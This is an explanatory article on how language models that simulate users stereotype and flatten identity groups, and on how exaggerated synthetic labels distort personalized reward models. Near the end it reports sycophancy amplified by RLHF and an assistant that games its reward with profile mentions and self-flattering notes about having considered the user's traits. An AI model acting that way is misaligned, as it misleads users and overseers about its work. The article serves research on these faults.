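A simulated person can be wrong about a group in the same way outsiders are. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered open questions as themselves, and 100 nonmembers answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, then each answered 100 times in the role of a member. The researchers removed explicit identity words such as "woman" before comparing the texts.

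The first harm they describe is misportrayal, which means that a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the members' own answers. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per group for a question about what life is like for that group in American society, and 48 for two political questions. When the models played a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the 24 comparisons and 27 of the 48. For nonbinary people, the figures were 16 and 32. For white people, they were 23 and 15, so the models' answers usually resembled the outsiders' on the question about being white but usually did not on the political questions. The political figures for Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48) were just over half.

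One political question was about immigration, including legal status, border security and family-based migration. Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that its view might differ because of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Eyesight has little to do with whether someone supports a path to legal status, but a sighted person imagining blindness might well give this kind of reason.

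The second harm is flattening, or too little variety within a group. It appeared in nearly all models, groups and measures. When the researchers reduced each answer to a five-point rating, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. The human participants rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, which may account for some of the narrowness. But measures based directly on the text also found too little variety. Simulated nonbinary people, for instance, tended to describe the same problem of others ignoring their pronouns, while a real participant said that either "he" or "they" was fine. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the answers incoherent before their meanings became as varied as those of human answers.

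The evidence for flattening is stronger than the evidence for misportrayal. The counts show how often the models' answers were closer to outsiders' answers than to members', but not by how much, and members and outsiders often wrote similar answers. The six measures also use the same texts, so they are not independent. Some participants probably used a chatbot. One researcher judged that 8 of the 100 outsiders imitating women had done so, compared with none of the women. Chatbot use would make the imitations look more like the models' answers. In a supplementary analysis, the models' answers differed more from one identity to another than even the outsiders' imitations did, which is more direct evidence of exaggeration.

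### Emotions by gender

Emotions are easier to check, because people can report what they felt. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) used a survey called ISEAR, in which about 3,000 people from 37 countries described events that had made them feel each of seven emotions. The researchers gave five models the 7,586 usable descriptions and asked them to name the main emotion they would feel in the role of a man and in the role of a woman. They worded each role in three ways, which gave nearly 114,000 answers per gender. The models named anger 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women. They named sadness 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. Llama-2-70B named anger five times as often for men as for women, while Mistral-7B and GPT-4 had the smallest differences.

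The events were the same for both roles, so the models clearly used gender to decide. To find out whether they were right to do so, the researchers had Llama-2-13B choose from the seven emotions and compared its choices with what the respondents had reported. Recall is the share of reported cases of an emotion that the model recognized. Precision is the share of its answers naming that emotion that were correct. Dividing the two shows how often the model named an emotion relative to how often people reported it:

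named / reported = recall / precision

The model named anger 1.8 times as often as reported for men (0.93 / 0.51) and 0.6 times as often as reported for women (0.49 / 0.81). It named sadness 2.1 times as often as reported for women and about as often as reported for men. These results show exaggeration as well as stereotyping.

Because ISEAR participants were all asked about every emotion, the comparison cannot show whether men are angry more often than women in daily life. It does show that assigning a model a gender can distort its reading of an event for which the person's actual emotion is on record. One woman described a serious argument with someone dear to her and reported anger. Llama-2-7B answered "anger" when told to respond as a man and "sadness" when told to respond as a woman. A model that reads about Diane's quarrel with her brother could make the same mistake.

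### Emotions by religion

Much the same team repeated the experiment with religion in *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024). The models played Buddhists, Catholics, Hindus, Jews, Muslims and Protestants at three levels of observance, plus a nonreligious person. As a Buddhist who identifies with the culture but does not practice, Llama-2-7B named compassion in 55 percent of its answers, compared with less than 1 percent as a similar Catholic. It named shame in about 40 percent of its answers as a cultural or devout Jew and in 9 to 13 percent as a Protestant. When Llama-3-8B played a Jew, it often answered "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, instead of naming an emotion. GPT-4o showed only small differences, except for Buddhists.

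These results show a stereotype, but they don't show that it is exaggerated. Buddhism does teach compassion, and the researchers discuss whether the models were stereotyping or making an educated guess. ISEAR recorded its respondents' religion, so the team could have compared the models' answers with those of real believers, but did not. Still, some of the associations are doubtful even without human data. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models favored "ahimsa", a principle of nonviolence, while the Llama 3 models favored "krodha", which means anger. These can hardly both be the typical reaction of the same people to the same events.

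Refusal rates also varied by religion. Llama-2-13B refused to answer as a Jew 56 percent of the time and as a Muslim 32 percent of the time, but almost never as a nonreligious person. A developer who discards refusals from such a model would have fewer labels from some groups than from others.

Without an identity cue, models can make the opposite mistake and leave religion out. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models everyday ethical questions without giving them a profile. The models mentioned religion less often than people expected in a survey of 1,125 Americans, and least often on practical matters such as grief, marriage and family conflict. The benchmark overstates the typical gap because the researchers chose the 150 questions with the largest mismatch from a pool of 343.

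Together, the two tendencies can widen the difference between the two answers in a preference pair. In a pipeline such as PERSONA, the generic answer to Diane would probably leave out religion, while the version rewritten for her might make it central.

### How a voice can sway a choice

None of these studies had a simulated user choose between two answers, so any effect on preference labels is an inference. The effect would most likely come from text that a model writes before choosing. If the model begins its reasoning with "As a churchgoing woman, I would turn to my faith", it may then favor an answer that mentions a pastor over one that gives more useful advice. The same can happen earlier, when a model expands a short profile, because the judge cannot distinguish a sentence about heritage or faith that the model added from one that came from the person.

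An assumed emotion can affect the choice even without such words. Suppose one answer comforts a sad person and the other helps an angry person set conditions. A judge picks whichever answer fits the emotion it infers. If everyone is angry, a judge with the recall that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured for Llama-2-13B would pick the second answer for 93 percent of men and 49 percent of women. Men and women feel the same, but their preferences would appear to differ by 44 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference favoring the second answer would be about 2.6 for men and about zero for women.

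The effect may also be weaker in labeling than in conversation. When Wang and colleagues had the models judge whether messages were toxic, or rephrase complaints positively, the assigned identity made little difference. Choosing between two answers is closer to these tasks than to an open interview, especially if one answer is clearly better. The user's religion can influence the choice more when both answers are good and only one mentions it.

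Most of the models in these studies are old. Newer ones may write in a subtler voice, but the people they simulate are still too predictable. Across three model families and three American surveys, Bang and colleagues found that simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people.

A developer can test for a voice effect by changing the cue and keeping the advice the same. In answer A, "your pastor" could become "a friend you trust". If simulated churchgoers then lose their preference for A, the religious reference was responsible. Real churchgoers may care about the pastor too, so the developer needs to show them both versions before calling the simulated reaction exaggerated.

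## Why identity cues push models toward stereotyped answers

An identity cue is usually accurate, but simulated answers depend on identity more than real people's answers do. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Each calls for a different remedy. For example, rewording Diane's profile may help considerably if the model overreacts to whatever a prompt states, but it will not correct a false picture of churchgoers absorbed from the training text.

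### What people write about groups

Much of the text that mentions a group comes from people outside it. A churchgoing woman who posts about her week may write about her car and her brother without calling herself a churchgoer. The word is more likely to appear when somebody is discussing churchgoers as a type, usually in relation to religion. A model that learns from both kinds of text will associate the label mainly with discussions of the type. This would explain Wang and colleagues' finding that some simulated people sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members.

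Results from *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggest that training text alone isn't enough to cause exaggeration. The study compared three base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The models answered 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic issues while playing Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. They answered in their own words, and another model matched each answer to a survey option. The researchers then measured the distance between each pair of groups' answers. On average, this distance was 0.66 to 0.70 times the real one in the base models and 2.0 to 2.2 times the real one in the post-trained models.

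Training text alone therefore did not produce exaggeration on these questions, although it may supply the stereotypes that later training amplifies. Partisans also write a lot about themselves, so outsiders' views of them may influence models less than outsiders' views of, say, people with impaired vision. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on writing by members of a group and the other on writing by outsiders.

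### Overweighting what sets a group apart

People exaggerate group differences too, and Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, give a formal account of how. They start from the representativeness heuristic, an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to this idea, a trait comes to mind easily if it is more common in a group than elsewhere, even if most members of the group lack it. The measure is a ratio:

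representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | others)

Bordalo and colleagues illustrate it with the stereotype that people in Florida are old. The table gives their census figures, with the whole United States as the comparison group. The last column applies one of their formulas, in which the believed share is proportional to the true share × ratio^θ. Beliefs are accurate when θ is 0. The table uses θ = 2 only for illustration.

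| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 18.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 26.6% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 26.6% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 28.9% |

People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but they become the largest in the distorted belief. The same formula applies to the invented preferences of the Texan women, where 60 percent of churchgoers and 45 percent of the others prefer the answer that mentions a pastor. If each group serves as the comparison for the other, the believed shares are 83 and 20 percent, and the gap grows from 15 points to 64.

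The theory also predicts that beliefs about a group depend on which other group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a group of cartoon girls, 13 in T-shirts of one color and 12 in another, next to a group of boys. The girls' shirts were the same in both versions of the experiment, but the boys' shirts differed. When the boys wore the same mix of colors as the girls, 35 percent of participants later mistook the less common color for the more common one, compared with 46 percent when each group's less common color was missing from the other group. If language models behave similarly, a simulated churchgoer should give more religious answers when the prompt also describes someone who never goes to church.

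A further prediction is that exaggeration starts from a real difference, which psychologists call the kernel of truth. For average positions on a scale, Bordalo and colleagues write this as

believed average = true average + γ × (true average − other group's true average)

If the true averages are 4.5 and 3.5 and γ is 0.5, people believe they are 5 and 3. When the same γ applies to both groups, the gap ratio is 1 + 2γ.

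Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) estimated γ for six language models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. They asked the models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on ten issues from the American National Election Studies, then compared the answers with the positions Democrats and Republicans reported for themselves. The models' average γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, compared with 0.44 for people who answered the same question. If γ were the same for both parties, the estimated gap between them would be 2.2 to 4.3 times the real gap for the models and 1.9 times for people. On a questionnaire about moral values, four models exaggerated less than on the political issues, and Qwen2.5-72B exaggerated slightly more. Llama-3-8B had a γ of −0.33 on the questionnaire, which would shrink the gap to about a third of its real size.

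These estimates are only a rough guide to how models simulate users, because the models placed a party on a scale instead of answering as one of its voters. A party's program may be more extreme than the views of its average voter, which would raise γ without any stereotyping. The comparison with human guessers is fairer because they answered the same question, and the models exaggerated more than the humans did.

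Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether models exaggerate toward each party's most distinctive answers. On the political issues, all six models did so for Democrats, but for Republicans the average effect was negative in Llama-2-70B and close to zero in GPT-4. The evidence that models exaggerate real differences is therefore better than the evidence that the ratio explains how they do so. The theory also doesn't explain reversed differences, which were frequent in Chen and colleagues' surveys, although small samples probably caused some of them.

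### Giving the most common answer

A simpler explanation is that a model always gives the most common answer for a profile. This would exaggerate the difference between two groups only if their most common answers differed, as in the earlier example of groups that split 60/40 and 40/60. The most common age group is 20–44 in both Florida and the country as a whole, so a model that always named it would show no difference between them, whereas representativeness predicts a large one.

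People's beliefs fit representativeness better in such cases. Bordalo and colleagues used a survey in which liberals and conservatives rated, from 1 to 6, how much it matters to their moral judgments whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. The conservatives' most distinctive answers were well below their most common one. Other participants guessed that a typical conservative would answer 3.15, but the true average was 4.21. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive answer was also the most common, and the guess was 0.09 points off.

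Language models tend to repeat a single answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to choose answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, chose A in all 200 attempts. The researchers also simulated survey respondents, running each of 100 combinations of profile and question 50 times, and 57 combinations gave the same answer every time. Raising the temperature is not a practical solution. For some requested distributions, the model favored one option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

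Llama-3.3-70B shows the same problem in its probabilities. When Lutz and colleagues had it answer opinion questions as members of different groups, it assigned a probability above 0.999 to one option 88 percent of the time. It identified the majority opinion well but could not reproduce how opinions were divided.

False differences suggest that this is not the whole cause. Chen and colleagues' simulated groups with different levels of education were 74 points apart on who should provide for people, though the real groups barely differed. Real groups that similar nearly always have the same most common answer, so the model's estimate of the groups' views must also have been wrong.

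Exaggeration also persisted in Chen and colleagues' surveys when the models gave a probability for every option. That rules out the explanation only if η² was calculated from each profile's whole distribution, because reducing a distribution to its average or most likely option can make even accurate forecasts look exaggerated.

Suchecki and Florès's data allow a check that avoids this problem. The profiles explain 19 percent of the variance in real people's answers, so a model that gave each profile the average answer of the real people who fit it would produce only 19 percent of the total human variance. The two models produced 47 and 62 percent, so giving the average answer cannot explain the excess. Giving the most common answer might explain part of it, since a small shift in opinion can change which option is most common.

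In the same data, the models' guesses were inaccurate as well as too uniform. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average human answer for each profile. The simulated answers had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 with these estimates, compared with 1 for perfect guesses, and only 0.26 to 0.28 with the answers of the actual person behind each profile.

### Treating every stated fact as relevant

In conversation, people mention facts that bear on the subject. If a researcher tells a model that Diane goes to church and then asks which of two pieces of advice she would prefer, a natural reading is that church matters to the choice. A real churchgoer reads the advice without such a reminder. If this explanation is right, a fact should have more influence when the prompt includes it explicitly or when it resembles the subject of the question.

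Suchecki and Florès found that the attribute closest in meaning to a question usually had the most influence on the answer. Personal values, such as how important tradition is to someone, accounted for more than half of what the profile explained in Gemini's answers and about 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in real people's answers. Values do help predict opinions, but the models gave them too much weight.

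When the researchers then removed the most influential attribute from the profiles, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. When they removed the top three, the variation due to the profile fell by about half, and the remaining attributes replaced only 14 to 19 percent of the lost influence. Deleting "churchgoing" from Diane's profile should therefore weaken the stereotype, but some of that word's influence may pass to "Texas" or "58".

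This explanation also fits an example from Wang and colleagues' study, in which a simulated person with impaired vision based their view of immigration on not being able to see crowds at the border. The answer brought up eyesight because the prompt had mentioned it. That reasoning is less likely to come from a stereotype about blind people's politics. The two explanations are harder to separate for religion and party, because a churchgoer's faith may be relevant and a model may also have learned a stereotype about it.

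### Training a model to be an assistant

Post-training could increase exaggeration in two ways. First, it rewards models for following instructions, and a model told to play a churchgoing Texan follows the instruction most visibly by sounding like one. Recognizable characters may therefore earn higher ratings than believable ones, especially in role-play training. Second, post-training makes answers more uniform, which can turn a moderate preference into a near-certain one.

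The comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues fits both accounts. Their post-trained models separated the groups about three times as much as the base models did, but more uniform answers could have caused this without any change in what the models had learned about the groups. The post-trained models were also less accurate about which groups differ most, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models, which suggests some distortion beyond a uniform increase in group differences.

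Part of the difference may come from the prompts. The base models continued a dialogue between an interviewer and a participant, in which an earlier turn gave the participant's group. The post-trained models were told to simulate a member of the group. The experiments below show that interview prompts reduce stereotyped language even in post-trained models, so a fair comparison would use the same format for both kinds of model.

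Jang and colleagues provide better evidence that post-training causes uniformity. They asked models to choose options with stated probabilities and measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage of training, the average distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preference pairs and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained much further on code had a distance of 0.17, slightly less than the base model's 0.20, while the version trained to follow instructions had a distance of 0.54.

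This task involves no characters, so uniformity can arise without any reward for recognizable characters. It also arose in a Mistral model that, according to its developers, was post-trained to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. To isolate the effect of role-play training, researchers would need to add and remove role-play examples while keeping the rest of the training the same.

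Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue more broadly that post-training causes stereotyped simulation. They had seven pairs of base and post-trained models continue conversations in the human's role. The base models predicted real people's messages about as well as their own, but the post-trained models predicted people's messages much less well than their own. The prompts for this comparison specified only "a user", with no identity cue, so the result is about the variety of human language, not the size of gaps between groups.

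Post-training also affects models differently, and it weakened the average influence of attributes in at least one of the pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether the base versions of frontier models would also exaggerate less, because developers do not release them, as Grief-Albert and colleagues point out.

### Changing the cue and keeping the group

Lutz and colleagues tested the role of wording by describing the same group to models in different ways. In the simulated self-descriptions, names such as "Ms. Garcia" and an interview format each produced fewer marked words (words typical of one group's texts) than a direct instruction such as "You are a Hispanic woman". They also collected social media bios. For eight of the 15 groups, they had the models answer 100 opinion questions and compared the distribution of answers with that of real people.

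The table shows their regression results. The starting number is the prediction for a self-description by a white man with an explicit label and a direct instruction. The survey error is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.25 for random answers.

| Model | Marked words at the start | Change with a name | Change with interview format | Change in survey error, name | Change in survey error, interview |
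|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | −14.2 | −11.6 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 7 | −5.6 | −3.7 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 | −4.5 | −3.5 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | −18.9 | −15.3 | +0.001 | −0.006 |

Using names removed more marked words than the interview format did, perhaps partly because names carry less information. If a model does not connect "Ms. Garcia" with an ethnic group, it cannot stereotype her by that group or reproduce the group's real opinions. The survey results are consistent with this, since names made the answers clearly more accurate in only one model and slightly less accurate in another.

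The interview format is a better test because it states the same facts about the group as the explicit prompt. It still reduced marked words in every model, so the wording must have contributed to the stereotyped language. It also brought survey answers closer to real ones in four of the five models, but the survey error measures overall accuracy and does not show whether the gaps between groups became smaller.

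In a second experiment, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, explicit statements and past conversations as identity cues. The researchers gave seven models 1,666 questions and writing requests. The questions included whether the user should see a doctor, what salary to expect and who was at fault in a quarrel. The models answered as assistants rather than playing the user. The researchers tested whether the answers differed significantly between groups for each of 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race.

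| Identity cue | Combinations with a significant difference, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 1 |
| Earlier conversation between a real person and a chatbot | 9 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 |

Older users received salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, and advice to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. This supports the idea that models treat an explicit fact as relevant to the question. However, a count of significant results does not measure how large the differences are. An earlier conversation is also a noisier cue than a direct statement, and its topic, which the researchers did not control for, can influence the next answer.

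The choice of cue can reverse a result. Scores were often higher for Black users and lower for white users when the cue was past conversations, but explicit statements reversed this order on the tasks about quarrels and political writing. Results from testing a labeling model with one type of cue may therefore not hold for another.

### What a prompt writer can change

The interview format is probably the best change to try first, because it keeps the information about the group. In Lutz and colleagues' regressions, it removed roughly half of the marked words. It improved survey accuracy much less, reducing error by about 2 to 10 percent in the four models that improved. The format can also make a model stop playing its assigned role. For some groups, every one of Gemma-3-27B's self-descriptions in this format was a refusal or identified the writer as an AI, so a developer should count unusable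 outputs separately for each group.

Names make the text less stereotyped, but they are less suitable for preference labels because a developer cannot tell which group the model has inferred. Moving an explicit cue from the user's message to the system prompt is not a reliable solution either. Weeber and colleagues found weaker effects there, but they acknowledge that an earlier study by Neumann and colleagues found stronger ones.

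A warning about stereotypes can help some models. Jeoung and colleagues explained the representativeness heuristic in the prompt, asked for reasons, or had the model revise its first answer in light of the explanation. They used an index of how exclusively a model linked its most distinctive answer to one party, relative to how common that answer really was in the party. On political issues, GPT-4's index fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, while real respondents scored 18. Qwen2.5-72B's index hardly changed, and the explanation alone raised Llama-3-8B's from 11 to 17. The index does not measure the gap between groups, so developers who add a warning still have to check that gap against human data.

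Changing the wording between calls can add variety to a model's answers. Jang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and the phrasing of the question, which reduced the error in simulated survey results by 21 percent at no extra cost. Asking GPT-4o directly for the distribution of answers reduced the error by more than half, from 0.46 to 0.22, but that prompt covered the whole population and contained no profiles. Randomized wording has a drawback for individual labels. If Diane prefers answer A under one phrasing and answer B under another, the variation comes from the prompt, not from differences among women like her.

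The developer can also leave out attributes that have no plausible connection to the question. In Suchecki and Florès's experiment, removing the three most influential attributes halved the variation due to the profile, but those attributes were often also the most informative. For Diane's question about her brother, the profile may need to include her church attendance but probably not her political party.

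None of these experiments measured preference labels, so a developer should test a prompt change on a sample of answer pairs before using it for a whole dataset. One version of the prompt could begin with "You are a churchgoing woman from Texas", and another could give the same facts as Diane's replies to an interviewer. If her preferred answer in a pair changes more often between the two versions than when the same prompt is repeated, the label depends on how the prompt introduced her, and that pair is a good candidate for human raters.

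## How exaggerated labels distort a personalized reward model

A reward model trained on exaggerated labels favors the usual choice of a user's group too strongly, even over a better answer, and it needs too much evidence before it treats someone as an exception. No published experiment seems to have measured the whole process in real groups, from exaggerated labels to a distorted reward model, so this conclusion relies on a simple model of preferences and on studies of the separate steps.

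### A preference in three parts

Suppose that the difference between a user's rewards for answers A and B is the sum of three parts:

d = s + g + u

The shared part, s, is the same for everyone and might reflect that A is clearer. The group part, g, is what members of the user's group have in common, relative to the average of all groups. The individual part, u, is how far the user departs from her group. For Diane, g might reflect that churchgoers like religious advice somewhat more than other people, and u might reflect that she has already talked to her pastor.

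Data from real annotators support giving the reward model a separate part for the individual. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models to predict how annotators judged texts, such as whether a text is offensive. The models predicted these judgments better when the input included the annotator's demographic attributes, and better still when it included an ID for the individual annotator.

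A simulator that exaggerates multiplies the group part by a factor k greater than 1 and shrinks the individual part by a factor c less than 1:

d(simulated) = s + k × g + c × u

The first change corresponds to the oversized group gaps that Chen and colleagues measured, and the second to the narrow spread within simulated groups.

If a Bradley–Terry model's only input about the user is their group, it learns a reward difference between answers A and B of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of the group's labels that favor A. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one has religious framing, and 60 percent of churchgoing women in Texas prefer that one, compared with 40 percent of an equally large comparison group. The correct difference for the churchgoers is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If simulated churchgoers prefer the religious answer 90 percent of the time, the model learns ln(0.9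 / 0.1) = 2.20. If individual differences play no role, k is 2.20 / 0.41, or about 5.4.

When individual differences do exist, shrinking them also raises the learned reward. If they follow a normal curve with standard deviation τ, a good approximation is

learned difference ≈ (s + k × g) / √(1 + 0.35 × c² × τ²)

With τ = 2, meaning strong personal tastes, a 60 percent share corresponds to a group part of 0.63. A simulator that only removed the individual differences (c = 0) would produce a share of 65 percent. To reach 90 percent, it would need a k of only 3.5. A developer who sees a learned reward 5.4 times too large therefore cannot tell from that number how much of the error comes from the exaggerated group part (k) and how much from the missing individual differences (c).

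The derivation assumes that the three parts add together and that the shared part is correct. It uses one k for every question, although real simulators exaggerate some differences, miss others and reverse a few. It also assumes that the simulator samples each choice with the probability it assigns to that choice. If it always outputs the more likely choice instead, the labels become unanimous and the learned difference grows until something in the training limits it.

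A k of 5.4 is also fairly high. In this example, it means the gap between the two groups grows fourfold, from 20 points to 80. The median growth for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on American attitudes was 2.3-fold, which would give shares of 73 and 27 percent and a learned difference of 0.99, about 2.5 times the correct one.

### What synthetic labels still get right

Exaggerated differences between groups largely cancel out in a reward model that ignores profiles. If one group prefers the religious answer 90 percent of the time and an equally large group prefers it 10 percent of the time, the pooled share is 50 percent, the same as with the true shares of 60 and 40 percent. Exaggeration distorts a model that conditions on the profile, because that model learns each group's exaggerated share.

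This may explain why synthetic labels work well for general quality. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal budgets on human and synthetic preference data, at $1.30 per human example and one to two cents per synthetic one. They trained three open models on each kind of data and had another language model compare the results with reference answers. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness. Human data did better in two of the three models, but only with $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data.

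These experiments used profiles only to make the questions more varied and did not test whose preferences the labels represented. The judge may also have some of the same preferences as the model that generated the labels, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The results therefore support using synthetic labels to learn s but provide no evidence about g or u.

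### When a user does not fit her group

If the reward model has no information about a churchgoer except her group, exaggeration does not change which of two otherwise equal answers it scores higher. Whether the share of these women who prefer the religious answer is the true 60 percent or a simulated 90 percent, the model scores that answer higher and is wrong about the 40 percent who actually prefer the other. Exaggeration makes a difference when the model also has evidence about the individual.

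Suppose that each woman either likes religious framing or does not, and that each of her past choices has a 70 percent chance of matching her taste. Each choice of a plain answer then lowers the log-odds that she likes religious framing by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If the log-odds start at their true value of 0.41, one such choice lowers them to −0.44, a probability of 39 percent, and the prediction changes. If they start at 2.20, the probability falls to 79 percent after one choice, 62 percent after two and 41 percent after three, so the prediction changes only after the third. With the milder k of 2.5, it would change after the second.

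The table shows how often the model then identifies a woman's taste correctly.

| Past choices | Likes religious framing, true prior | Likes it, exaggerated prior | Does not like it, true prior | Does not like it, exaggerated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 97% | 78% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| 9 | 90% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

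Exaggeration lowers accuracy only for the 40 percent who do not like religious framing, and raises it for the other 60 percent. After five choices, it increases the error rate among the 40 percent from 16 to 47 percent. Overall accuracy falls only from 84 to 79 percent, so a developer who looks only at the average may not notice the problem.

The example assumes that the reward model weighs each past choice correctly, but the model has to learn that weight from simulated users too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, note that synthetic users are perfectly consistent by construction, whereas human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9 on the usual scale. If simulated choices matched a user's taste 95 percent of the time, the model in this example would correctly learn to change its prediction after one contrary choice. But it would be far too certain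 after two, putting the probability that the woman likes religious framing at 2 percent instead of the correct 22 percent.

The opposite error occurs if simulated dissent is random. If every simulated churchgoer has the same taste and picks the plain answer one time in ten by chance, one churchgoer's contrary choice doesn't help predict her next choice. Such data gives a model no basis for treating any churchgoer as an exception. A developer can test for this by checking whether simulated users who go against their group once are more likely to do so again.

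### Selection and training push further

An exaggerated group part can also outweigh the quality of the answer. Suppose a plain answer earns 1.5 more points of reward than a religious one because it is clearer. For churchgoers, the true reward difference between the religious answer and the plain one is then 0.41 − 1.5 = −1.09, so only 25 percent of them would prefer the religious answer. The exaggerated model calculates 2.20 − 1.5 = 0.70, predicts that 67 percent would prefer the religious answer, and selects it.

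Such mistakes become more common as a system relies more heavily on the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the mechanism for a different fault, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original assistant has a known ideal result:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before) × e^(β × reward)

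Here β is the strength of the optimization. Training makes any feature that correlates with high reward more frequent, whether or not anyone wanted it. If religious framing adds a fixed amount Δ to the reward and is independent of an answer's other qualities, training multiplies the odds of a religious answer by e^(βΔ). At β = 1, that factor is 1.5 for the true difference and 9 for the exaggerated one.

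Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which 20 percent of the assistant's drafts for churchgoers are religious and the drafts' general quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the reward scale.

| How the system uses the reward | Religious answers, true reward | Religious answers, exaggerated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 20% |
| Best of 4 drafts | 27% | 53% |
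| Best of 16 drafts | 33% | 88% |
| Training with β = 1 | 27% | 69% |
| Training with β = 2 | 36% | 95% |

Strong enough training would make nearly every answer religious even with an accurate reward, because that reward still favors religious answers 60 percent to 40. An exaggerated reward would produce the same result much sooner. The effect also depends on the share of drafts that were religious before training. If that share were only 1 percent, training with β = 1 and the exaggerated reward would raise it to 8 percent.

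Shapira and colleagues also tested their analysis on real reward models. Reward gaps favoring agreement were common, and the assistant's behavior drifted in every configuration they tried. Applying the same mathematics to group preferences is an analogy, but the formulas hold for any feature of an answer.

A similar fault appeared in personalization. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-4o score answers for users with written profiles and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs, then used it to train an assistant. The assistant learned to mention the profile explicitly and to add notes in which it claimed that the answer considered a particular attribute of the user.

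The assistant trained on Bradley–Terry rewards gave answers averaging 995 tokens (word fragments), compared with 409 for an assistant trained with a reward model that wrote a critique before scoring. After correction for length, the Bradley–Terry assistant won 52 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o, and the other won 60 percent. The language model that judged the answers still rated the Bradley–Terry assistant much better than the untrained one. The profiles described individuals, often by occupation and habits, and the researchers did not measure differences between groups. The experiment shows that an assistant can exploit a reward for mentioning the profile, which is how an exaggerated religious preference would probably surface in Diane's advice.

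### Why a simulated test set misses the problem

The exaggerated model will do well when a developer tests it on held-out simulated labels. In the running example, both the accurate and the exaggerated model choose the religious answer for every churchgoer, so they have the same accuracy on any test. Their log loss differs, with the exaggerated model scoring better on simulated labels and the accurate model scoring better on real ones.

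| Reward model | Accuracy, simulated labels | Log loss, simulated labels | Accuracy, real labels | Log loss, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated (predicts 90%) | 90% | 0.33 | 60% | 0.98 |
| Accurate (predicts 60%) | 90% | 0.55 | 60% | 0.67 |

The exaggerated model ranks first on the simulated test because it has the lowest loss there, but on real labels its loss is higher than 0.69, the loss from giving each option a 50% chance.

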